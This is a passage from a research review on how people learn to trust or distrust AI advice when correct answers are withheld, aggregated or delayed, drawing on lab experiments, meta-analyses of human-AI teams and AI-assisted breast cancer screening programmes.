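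With new participants, the formula's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the trust ratings, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in trust, even though everyone had seen every correct answer. Some of the remaining variation probably reflects differences in how people use a ten-point scale. The AI's accuracy over the last five problems had a weaker correlation with the ratings, 0.35. The difference between the AI's accuracy and the participant's own had the weakest, 0.25, although that comparison is more relevant to choosing whose answer to use.

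Trust ratings were related to what doctors did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures don't prove that changes in trust caused the errors. Some doctors may be more trusting than others, and they would account for most of the high-trust cases.

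The AI in this experiment was a simulation that gave right and wrong answers at random. In the calibrated version, an answer with 80% confidence had an 80% chance of being right, whatever the subject. As in the chatbot experiments, participants therefore couldn't learn which kinds of question the AI got wrong, and its displayed confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right than its last result. The 30 people who answered science questions with an overconfident version could learn more from feedback, because the answers it gave with 95% confidence were right only about 80% of the time.

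Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether asking for trust ratings affected decisions. Accuracy was 61.9% with the ratings and 60.2% without them, so asking for them probably made little difference. They did not run a similar comparison without feedback.

Srinivasan and Thomason then used the trust ratings to decide when the AI should intervene. If a participant's last rating was below 5, the AI explained why its answer might be right, and if the rating was above 8, it explained why the answer might be wrong. This reduced wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Because participants gave each rating just after seeing the correct answer, the same thresholds might work less well for users who rarely see correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that such users may instead adjust their trust based on how sure they are of their own decision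 and how they think their expertise compares with the AI's.

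## What people go by when answers are withheld, summarised or delayed

Experiments suggest that people who never see the correct answers judge an AI largely by how often it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer. Agreement can be a useful guide, but it favours an AI that makes the same mistakes they do. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy partly corrects this. When the outcome comes only after a series of decisions, people have to work out which decision and which piece of advice caused it.

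### Telling good advisors from bad without the answers

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people can recognise a good advisor without feedback. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds, judged which box had more, and rated how sure they were. They then heard a recorded opinion from one of four virtual advisors, each with her own face and voice, and gave a final answer. The program adjusted the difficulty so that participants would be right about 71% of the time on their own.

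Two of the advisors were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and they could work out the right answer from it because there were only two options. The other half heard no tone.

Participants met each advisor 100 times. In both groups, more accurate advisors had more influence on participants' answers, as did advisors whose confidence was informative. Pescetelli and Yeung found no significant difference between the groups in either effect, but with only 23 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. When participants without feedback rated the advisors, their preference for the accurate ones fell just short of statistical significance.

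Pescetelli and Yeung think that people without feedback use their own confidence in place of the answers. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer can infer that an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong, but someone who is guessing learns almost nothing from a disagreement. Suppose a participant feels sure on half the trials and is right on 90% of those, but is right on only 52% of the rest. By the agreement formula, the two kinds of advisor would differ as follows.

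| Trials | Agreement with the 80%-accurate advisor | Agreement with the 60%-accurate advisor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.6% | 54.2% | 8.4 points |
| Participant feels sure | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Participant is nearly guessing | 51.2% | 50.4% | 0.8 points |

Someone who focuses mainly on the trials where they feel sure can therefore tell the advisors apart more easily. But counting every agreement equally would also have put the advisors in roughly the right order, so this experiment can't show which rule people used.

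After each block of 50 trials, the participants without the tone still learned what percentage of their own final answers had been correct, a summary many workers never get. They could therefore see that they were doing better than chance, which people need to know before they can treat agreement as a good sign.

These results don't contradict what Jones and colleagues found without feedback, because the chatbot experiments had removed agreement as a clue.

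Pescetelli and Yeung also describe an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues on pairs of people. Pairs who could talk did better together than their more accurate member did alone, even without feedback after each trial, while pairs who had feedback but could not talk showed no such benefit. On some tasks, knowing how sure a partner is may therefore be more useful than knowing the partner's record. But an AI's stated confidence may be a worse guide than a person's.

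### When the AI shares a person's mistakes

Agreement is a good sign only if the person and the advisor tend to make different mistakes. In a second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. Two of the new advisors each agreed with the participant on about 80% of trials, but one was right 80% of the time and the other only 60%. The less accurate advisor agreed on 79% of trials when the participant was right and 83% when the participant was wrong, so her agreement was, if anything, slight evidence that the participant was wrong.

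Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them often, and their ratings showed no sign that they had noticed who was accurate. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings more than agreement did, but when two advisors were equally accurate, participants still preferred the one who agreed with them more often.

Participants without feedback made better use of advice than their ratings suggest. Accurate advisors had slightly more influence on their final answers than less accurate ones, although the effect was only borderline significant. Confidence may explain this, because people usually felt surer when they were right, and accurate advisors agreed with them more often on those trials. Judging advisors by whether they agree with confident answers would mislead someone who felt surest when they were wrong.

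Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar preference for agreement when the advisor was an AI. They first asked 315 people on Mechanical Turk to predict the outcomes of speed dates, to learn which cases people felt sure about and what most people answered. In the main experiment, 301 others began with 20 cases that people tended to feel sure about. Lu and Yin set the AI's predictions to match the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Because participants didn't always give the majority answer themselves, they agreed with the AI on 45%, 67% and 90% of the cases, respectively.

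Everyone then judged the same ten cases, which people tended to feel unsure about, and saw the same AI predictions. Nobody saw a correct answer at any stage. Any difference in how much participants relied on the AI in these cases must therefore have come from what they experienced earlier.

The participants who relied most on the AI were those it had agreed with most often. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they were about half a standard deviation more likely to switch than participants in the lowest-agreement group. Their final answers also matched the AI's more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. This held whether the AI was right or wrong, so agreement had made them more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors.

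Lu and Yin made all three AIs equally accurate on the first 20 cases, but the AIs differed in how useful they were. The third column of this table is calculated from their design.

| AI's agreement with the majority | AI's accuracy | Cases where the AI or the majority was right | Later reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 14 of 20 | Highest |
| 70% | 70% | 17 of 20 | In between |
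| 40% | 70% | 20 of 20 | Lowest |

The AI that always matched the majority made the same six mistakes as most people, so it could not have corrected any of them. The AI that agreed with the majority on 40% of cases was right on all six of those and wrong on six others that most people got right. Participants relied on this AI least, although someone who knew when to follow it could in principle have got all 20 cases right.

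The same habit could lead a worker to prefer a less accurate AI. Suppose an insurance claims handler is convinced that late claims are fraudulent. Out of 100 claims, she decides 80 correctly and wrongly rejects 20 honest ones that arrived late. One AI, trained on her past decisions, makes the same 20 mistakes. Another gets all the late claims right but makes ten mistakes elsewhere, so it is right 90% of the time. If she never learns which claims were honest, she sees only that the first AI agrees with her on all 100 claims and the second on 70. The first would seem to make no mistakes, while the second would seem to make 30, including 20 on the late claims she is most certain about.

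The claims handler may also be slow to change her mind. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion and form a view of an advisor quickly, and that advisors may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If people treat software the same way, several disagreements in the first week could lower her opinion of the better AI for a long time.

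### How sure people feel when they agree or disagree

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, people tended to feel sure about all 20 early cases. Real work also includes doubtful cases, so Lu and Yin varied people's confidence in a third experiment, where again no one saw any answers. The AI matched the majority on eight of 12 early cases and contradicted it on four. The groups differed in whether people tended to feel sure or unsure about most of the agreements, and in whether they tended to feel sure or unsure about the disagreements.

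In Lu and Yin's study, participants who felt sure when they agreed with the AI relied on it less later if they also felt sure when they disagreed with it. The drop was just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Among participants who felt unsure when they agreed, feeling sure when they disagreed made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin had expected confident disagreement to lower reliance and confident agreement to raise it.

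One possible reason is that participants were comparing the AI with themselves. Those who had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about tended to think it was less accurate, but they also thought they were less accurate themselves. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when an AI contradicts them on one of the few things they feel sure about. For example, a trainee who knows one part of the job well could defer to the AI even on that part.

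This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment. The groups differed in how often they actually agreed with the AI, with averages ranging from 6.6 to 8.3 of the 12 cases. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of the 402 participants who had agreed with the AI on eight cases or fewer. Selecting people by how they behaved after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

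### What an accuracy figure can correct

An employer who can't give staff the answer to every case may still be able to tell them how often the AI is right. Lu and Yin tested this aggregate feedback with 466 people in their second experiment. The AI agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases, and was right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then saw its accuracy on those cases before moving on to the ten doubtful ones.

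Participants who saw a figure of 80% agreed with the AI more often than those who saw 50%, by 0.39 standard deviations. How often the AI had agreed with them earlier no longer had a reliable overall effect on their reliance.

The accuracy figure may not be the only reason agreement mattered less. The gap between high and low agreement was only 30 percentage points in this experiment, compared with 60 in the first, so agreement would probably have mattered less anyway. The experiment had no group that saw no figure, so it can't show how much less. Still, among participants who learned that the AI was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often were, if anything, less likely to switch to its answers later, which is not just a weaker version of the earlier effect. That difference could be due to chance, though.

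Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate AI concluded that they were bad at the task themselves. This inference has some basis in arithmetic. If an AI is right on 16 of 20 yes-or-no cases and a person disagrees with it on ten, the person was right on between 6 and 14. If they disagree on only four, the person was right on between 12 and 20. People who know the AI's accuracy and remember how often they disagreed with it can therefore roughly estimate their own accuracy. In Lu and Yin's design, the majority answer was right on 14 cases under both levels of agreement, so participants who took frequent disagreement as proof of their own incompetence would have drawn too strong a conclusion.

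In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied what happens when people see several performance figures at once. They summarise earlier experiments by Yin and colleagues (2019), which found that laypeople's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told to expect and the accuracy they later observe. Rechkemmer and Yin added a confidence score for each of the AI's predictions. Their participants made 40 predictions about speed dates. Before starting, they read how accurate the AI had been on a large set of earlier cases, and partway through they learned how accurate it had been in practice.

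Participants thought predictions were more likely to be right when the AI had higher confidence scores, but they were not reliably more willing to follow them. Higher figures for both kinds of accuracy did make participants more willing, and observed accuracy had a particularly large effect once people had seen it. Rechkemmer and Yin varied confidence between groups, so this does not mean that people ignore the difference between a high-confidence and a low-confidence prediction from the same AI. Other research they cite found that people trust an AI more in cases where its confidence is higher.

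Rechkemmer and Yin think people may give observed accuracy too much weight, since it comes from only a few cases. If an AI is right 70% of the time in the long run, its accuracy over 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. One employee could easily see it score 60% while another sees it score 80%, and they could form opposite opinions of it.

A larger sample would solve that problem, but a single accuracy figure still wouldn't show which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, or whether its mistakes overlap with the user's. All three AIs in Lu and Yin's first experiment would have had the same figure, 70%, although one could not have corrected any of the majority's mistakes and another could have corrected them all. Seeing that figure might have stopped participants from favouring the AI that agreed with them, but it would have given them no reason to favour the one that could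 help them most.

People may also apply the figure to the wrong cases. The figure in Lu and Yin's second experiment came from cases that people felt sure about, and participants then used it to judge predictions on cases they felt unsure about. Every group saw the same later predictions, so participants who had seen a figure of 80% got no better advice than those who had seen 50%. A hospital or bank could make the same mistake with an AI supplier's accuracy figure if its patients or customers differ from those in the supplier's test.

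### When one late score covers many decisions

Even people who learn the outcome may misjudge what caused it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, the researchers analysed how 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft. One AI recommended how many to send to defend the player's aircraft carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each. The final score depended on the damage to both carriers, so a poor result could be due to any of up to 14 recommendations or to the player's own choices.

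Players tended to score best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI generally favoured sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The attack's start time mattered less. The most useful response to a bad score was therefore to override the defence AI more often.

Players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, even if they defended the same way. They also tended to become more cautious overall after heavy losses than after big wins, although the best strategy involved taking more risk. There was no clear difference after milder wins and losses. The researchers conclude that players misjudged which decisions had caused the bad result and blamed the wrong AI.

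The researchers inferred this blame from how people played. After each game, they asked players how much they trusted each AI and whether either had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. The researchers also mention another possible reason for the later attacks. Both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who blamed weak defence might hold back the attack to keep some aircraft in reserve. That would still have been the wrong correction, but it would not show that the player blamed the attack AI.

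The scores were also a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Players had well-trained AIs in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores tended to be highest. Anyone who judged the AIs by the final score would have been inclined to trust the worse ones. Something similar could happen in an office where staff use an old program for routine cases and a better one for difficult ones.

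The evidence is limited because the main analysis of attack timing appears to rest on fewer than 30 recorded transitions from one game to the next, judging by the reported standard errors. The researchers also identified the best strategy from the scores in these particular games and could not prove that it was optimal.

The experiment can show little about the effect of delay alone, because every player received the final score at the same point. Players could also see a running score during play, which gave them some earlier clues about how they were doing. The difficulty may have been mostly that one result reflected many decisions and two advisors. A lender who learns after two years that a borrower has defaulted at least knows which loan it was and, with good records, what the AI recommended. A military commander or an emergency coordinator is closer to the players' position.

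The researchers say earlier work has paid comparatively little attention to delayed outcomes when several AIs are involved. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues recommend isolating the effect of delay. An experimenter could do this by showing one group the result of each decision immediately and another group the same results several decisions later. The effect of the share of cases with answers needs a separate test. Fogliato and colleagues stopped the feedback after a first phase, whereas a workplace that checks a random sample of its cases would keep providing it.

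## How common feedback is in the literature, and whether it goes with better teams

Few experiments on AI-assisted decisions show participants the correct answers. Only 6 of the 124 studies surveyed in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai and colleagues, 2021) gave feedback on outcomes, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). Lai and colleagues did not discuss this finding.

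Feedback was more common in the 74 papers that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined in their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Ten of the papers included conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 measured effects. Participants received feedback after every trial for 94 of those effects and once every 30 trials for the other four.

These counts may not hold for all research on advice from machines, because the survey covers computer-science conferences from 2018 on. Berger and colleagues think a wider search would better represent older fields, such as human factors and the psychology of judgement.

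Lai and colleagues also found that researchers tend to choose tasks for which a dataset already exists. Predicting re-offending is popular partly for this reason. These datasets include the outcomes, so an experimenter can immediately tell participants whether a defendant re-offended, while a court would have to wait years to find out.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). For example, if an AI gets 75% of cases right, the team gets 72%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.3.

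The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. Teams did better than either partner when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, while the team scored 69% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

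The overall pattern also holds for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, and its human-AI teams also did worse on average than the better partner working alone. It does not compare experiments with and without feedback.

### Teams with and without feedback

To make that comparison for the older experiments, Berger and colleagues coded each of the 370 effects for design features that might help people learn. Two researchers independently coded each effect. The team then estimated complementarity, which they call synergy, for experiments with and without feedback.

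| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), 272 effects | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), 98 effects | 2.4 |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effects | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects | 21 |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 effects | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 effects | 0.6 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, so each has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if feedback is related to complementarity than if it isn't. Someone who started with even odds would end up 70% sure of a relationship after a Bayes factor of 2.4, and 95% sure after one of 21. A factor of 0.6 would lower their confidence to 37%.

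Across all the experiments, the estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. (This is slightly more than the gap between −0.17 and 0.12 because each figure is the median of a separate distribution.) Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, at 0.60 with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and feedback seemed to matter little when it didn't.

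In their interpretation, explanations help only if people can check them. An explanation shows which features of a case the AI used, and the correct answer shows whether relying on those features worked. Without the answer, a plausible explanation might make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

However, every interval for experiments with feedback includes zero, so none of the three rows clearly shows that teams with feedback beat both partners. Only the interval for explanations without feedback excludes zero, so the table's firmest finding is that teams did badly in those experiments.

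### Whether feedback is the cause

None of the 74 papers randomly assigned some participants to get feedback and others not, so the comparison is between experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Ahn and colleagues did randomise both feedback and explanations in the speed-dating experiments, and found that explanations did not change the effect of feedback.

The most favourable figure, 0.30, comes from 24 effects in at most five papers. These include the experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law-school admission questions, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. A team can gain the most when its members are equally good and make different mistakes, as in the worked example with cases A and B. If experiments without feedback more often used an AI far better than the participants, they would show less complementarity even if feedback had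 no effect.

The larger group of 98 effects may also draw heavily on one experiment. The paper's supplement attributes 48 effects to the experiment in which Tejeda Lemus and colleagues asked people to sort distorted photographs. That would be about half of the total, but the exact share is uncertain because the counts listed for the ten papers add up to 137, not 98. The statistical model groups effects from the same experiment, which should stop one experiment from dominating the estimate. But the photograph task may itself have favoured teams, because people are good at recognising everyday objects, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams do best on tasks that suit the human.

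To try to rule out such explanations, Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied, such as the type of task and which partner was more accurate. The direction of the results stayed the same in every model. This makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics accounts for the whole difference, but several together, or features that nobody coded, still could. The accuracy comparison is also crude because it records which partner was better but not by how much. An AI that is 2 percentage points more accurate than the human leaves far more room for a useful human contribution than one that is 30 points more accurate.

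Feedback also leaves most of the variation between experiments unexplained. Even after Berger and colleagues accounted for it, the true effects of different experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.1, three times the estimated difference of 0.34. Knowing that an experiment gave feedback would therefore do little to help predict how its teams performed.

Most papers report only average performance over all trials, which may hide part of the benefit of feedback. If a team gets 70% of its first ten cases right, 75% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten, the paper reports 75%, although the team has reached 80%. Berger and colleagues suggest that their estimate may be too low for this reason. That would be true if teams with feedback improved more than teams without it, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from averages.

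In the three studies where individual trials could be examined, participants gradually learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to go by. This is evidence of learning, though perhaps not the kind complementarity needs, because following a better AI more often only brings the team's score closer to the AI's own.

The paper has circulated under two titles. One title calls human learning "crucial". The other, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, is weaker and fits the evidence better. Descriptions of the results also vary in strength. In *Projects*, a summary on his website, Berger concludes that studies with feedback "tend to report positive human-AI synergy". In the abstract of the 2026 version, their synergy is only "tentatively higher" than that of other studies, and in the text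 the re-analysis is "by no means definitive". The survey by Lai and colleagues includes 5 studies with feedback according to the website and 6 according to the paper.

### Whether participants knew enough to decide well

Feedback is one way to learn how far to trust an AI, but an experimenter can also provide the necessary facts at the start. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that most experimenters do not provide enough information. In their view, researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants could, in principle, have worked out the best decision from the information they had.

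They applied this standard to 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues. It was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, such as relying on the AI too much. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, researchers also judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one that determined their pay, so participants who tried to earn as much as possible may not have been trying to maximize the score they were judged on.

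Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants are told that the AI correctly predicts whether a flight will be late 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. Its warnings of a delay are then right 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only 50% of the time if one flight in five is late. A participant who never sees an outcome can't tell which situation they are in, so a researcher who accuses them of over-reliance is blaming them for not knowing how often flights are late.

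Showing the outcome after each flight would let participants work out how often delays happen. But Hullman and colleagues note that people can learn little from a single trial, so an experiment that relies on feedback alone usually needs many trials. Researchers can avoid needing so many by stating how common delays are, or by showing a set of past flights with their outcomes before the first decision.

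One possible objection is that participants already know something about air travel. Hullman and colleagues reply that the experiment would then partly test whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' dataset. They recommend asking people for their own prediction before showing the AI's, so that the analysis can include what they know. They also say their argument doesn't assume people are perfectly rational. It uses the ideal decision-maker as a standard for measuring performance, and real participants may reason differently.

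Employees may be just as badly informed as participants, which is a more serious difficulty for applying their argument to work. If an airline never tells its booking agents how common delays are, an experiment that withholds the same figure might predict their performance quite well, but it wouldn't prove that the agents reason badly. Hullman and colleagues doubt that leaving out information makes an experiment realistic, because people at work have goals and beliefs that participants don't bring to an artificial task. They describe any extrapolation from a controlled experiment to the real world as "a leap of faith".

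Their criticism leaves the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found intact, because a team that scored below the AI did so regardless of what its members knew. But it does affect the explanation, since some of the shortfall may be due to missing information, which better instructions could supply even where trial-by-trial feedback is impossible.

### How much the average owes to feedback

If feedback does make teams look better, it can have raised the average result only slightly, because it was present for only 98 of the 370 effects (26%). If it raised each of those by 0.34, it raised the overall average by about 0.26 × 0.34, or 0.09, so the average without feedback would have been about −0.32 instead of −0.23. Even at the top of the credible interval, 0.69, feedback would have added only 0.18. These figures are approximate because the calculation weights every effect equally, which the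 meta-analysis did not.

Laboratory teams do outperform people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. By a similar calculation, to account for that whole advantage, feedback would have to raise performance by about 2.4 standard deviations in the experiments that gave it. No experiment with a randomised comparison has found an effect close to that size.

The possible gain from adding feedback is larger. If the other 74% of effects had also been 0.34 higher, the average would have risen by 0.25, from −0.23 to about 0.02. Teams would then have roughly matched the better partner, but not clearly beaten it.

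### Two readings of the difference

If feedback does account for the difference of 0.34, one interpretation is that the experiments that gave feedback overstate what teams achieve at work. Their participants had information that many workers never get, so an employer whose staff don't learn the outcomes should expect an effect closer to −0.17 than to 0.12.

Berger and colleagues favour the opposite reading, that experiments without feedback understate what teams could achieve. An employer would not expect a new employee to master a program in one session of 30 cases without practice or feedback, and might also be able to check some of the employee's cases and share the results.

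A bank could accept both readings and expect poor results from its current arrangements, but better ones if it found a way to give loan officers reliable feedback.

Berger and colleagues accept that the value of feedback depends on how kind the learning environment is. An experimenter can arrange accurate, prompt feedback for almost any task, but an employer may be unable to do so for decisions on ten-year loans.

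Experiments without feedback may also understate, in two respects, what people learn in workplaces without feedback. In the worked example, a person who saw no answers needed about 260 cases to learn from agreement with the AI what 30 answers would have taught them. Someone who uses the same AI every day could see 260 cases within weeks, while the typical participant stopped at 30. Many participants also could not have used agreement properly, because for 236 of the 370 effects they saw the AI's advice while making up their minds.

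Long experience could also make matters worse for staff who make the same mistakes as an AI. Workers may have to divide their attention among several duties, whereas participants in all 370 conditions had only one task.

The meta-analysis cannot show which of these influences is stronger, because all 370 effects come from laboratory or online experiments. Its data allow a comparison between experiments with and without feedback, but not between either group and teams in routine practice.

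## Medicine: answers that arrive late or for only some patients

Breast screening is useful for seeing how often workers learn whether an AI was right, because screening programmes count both the cancers they find and those that appear after an all-clear.

### From mammogram to biopsy

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through Germany's breast cancer screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging. Some recalled women have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine.

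Out of every 1,000 women, 118 had their cases discussed, 42 came back for more tests, about 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer. Radiologists therefore got a prompt answer only for the women who came back, roughly one in 24. The others were given the all-clear, and radiologists could only find out over time whether that was correct.

Other programmes recall even fewer women. The Dutch figures below come from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of screening without AI. The Swedish figures are for the AI group in MASAI, a large randomised trial. The group's recall and detection rates come from an interim analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Its rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after an all-clear and before the next screening, comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity,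 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Germany | Netherlands | Sweden (AI group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 42 | 36 | 22 |
| Cancer found at screening | 6.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Sent home with an all-clear | 958 | 964 | 978 |
| Interval cancer | Not reported | 1.6 | 1.55 |

### What happens after an AI alert

The AI's alert in the German study worked much like a laboratory trial. A radiologist first read the mammogram without the alert. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images as highly suspicious, the alert appeared and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

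Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. For the other 1,692 alerts, they got no prompt result unless the second radiologist had raised the case separately. If all 110 radiologists in the AI group shared the alerts equally, each saw about 20 in 20 months and learned the results of about 5. By comparison, a participant in a typical experiment with feedback learns 30 results in one session.

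The 1,156 rejected alerts matter most for judging whether radiologists knew when the AI was wrong. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer was just as common among the rejected alerts, radiologists turned down about 219 correct ones and chose no better than chance. If only 1% of the rejected alerts were correct, they turned down about 12 and chose very well. Eisemann and colleagues report detection and recall but not cancers diagnosed later, so either could be true.

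The AI also tagged 59% of the mammograms in this group as "normal". Radiologists overrode some of these tags, leading to 1,905 recalls, which found only 20 cancers. A radiologist judging by these recalls would conclude that the tag is almost always right, but they cover only about 1% of the tagged mammograms. If the radiologists and the AI both missed a cancer in the other 99%, it would show up later or not at all.

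### Cancers that appear after an all-clear

The Dutch programme found 704 cancers at screening, and another 162 appeared over the next two years. The German programme may miss a larger share. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for 2011 to 2016. If that rate still held during the study by Eisemann and colleagues, which found 2,881 cancers at screening, about 1,200 more would appear later.

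In a British review by Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, the cancers were found anywhere from 3 to 36 months after the all-clear. The evidence is weaker when a woman stays well until her next screening. A second clear mammogram suggests that the first reading was right, but both readings could have missed a slow-growing cancer. If the second mammogram shows a cancer, it may already have been visible on the first. *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* recommends looking back at the earlier images in these cases too.

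An interval cancer may have grown after the screening, so experts re-examine the old mammogram to judge whether anyone missed it. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 37 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme as potentially missed and found no visible signs of the other 82. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* lists similar reviews from other countries. Reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 18% of interval cancers in Wales and 22% in an Italian programme, where another 24% had shown minimal signs.

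Even when the cancer is certain, whether a radiologist should have seen it is partly a matter of opinion, and hindsight can affect that opinion. Godden and colleagues looked at 85 instances in which a radiologist had read the original mammogram and later took part in its review. Reviewers had judged all the cancers visible, at least with hindsight. In 53 instances, the radiologist had originally cleared the woman but said at the review that she should have been recalled. The Italian reviewers guarded against hindsight by mixing the mammograms under review with normal ones.

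These answers are also rare. At the Dutch rate of 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would have about eight interval cancers a year. If a third were visible on the original mammogram, as in the Swiss review, the radiologist would need more than ten years to collect 30 such cases.

Few hospitals would use the same AI for that long. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one gave it to 87.1%. Both gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, though not necessarily the same ones. *Is a score enough?* argues that radiologists' sense of what an AI's scores mean will lag behind a system that keeps changing.

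### Whether the result returns to the radiologist

Some programmes deliberately return results to the people who made the decisions. According to radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, BreastScreen Australia sends them the results of all biopsies every month. Every three months, each radiologist also gets a report showing how many readings they did, their recall rate, and how many cancers they found and missed. New radiologists must do 2,000 practice readings before they can report on their own.

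European guidelines also treat reviewing interval cancers as a way to check quality and teach staff. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* describes such audits as the main source of feedback in breast screening, although some radiologists also practise on test sets with known answers.

Breast radiologists may therefore learn more about their results than many other workers who use AI. But the Australian report, as the interviewees describe it, covers the radiologist's own record. A radiologist could learn from it that they missed three cancers without learning whether the AI had flagged them. To teach radiologists about the AI, a programme would have to store the AI's original advice on each case and show it beside the eventual result. Running the AI's current version on old images instead could mislead them about the version they had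 used.

### What higher detection rates can show

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI raised cancer detection from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, with a similar recall rate. Radiologists chose when to use the AI and tended to use it on easier mammograms, so the estimate depends on how well the adjustment worked.

The MASAI trial avoids this problem because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. It also followed them long enough to count interval cancers. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the results in January 2026. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly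 cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

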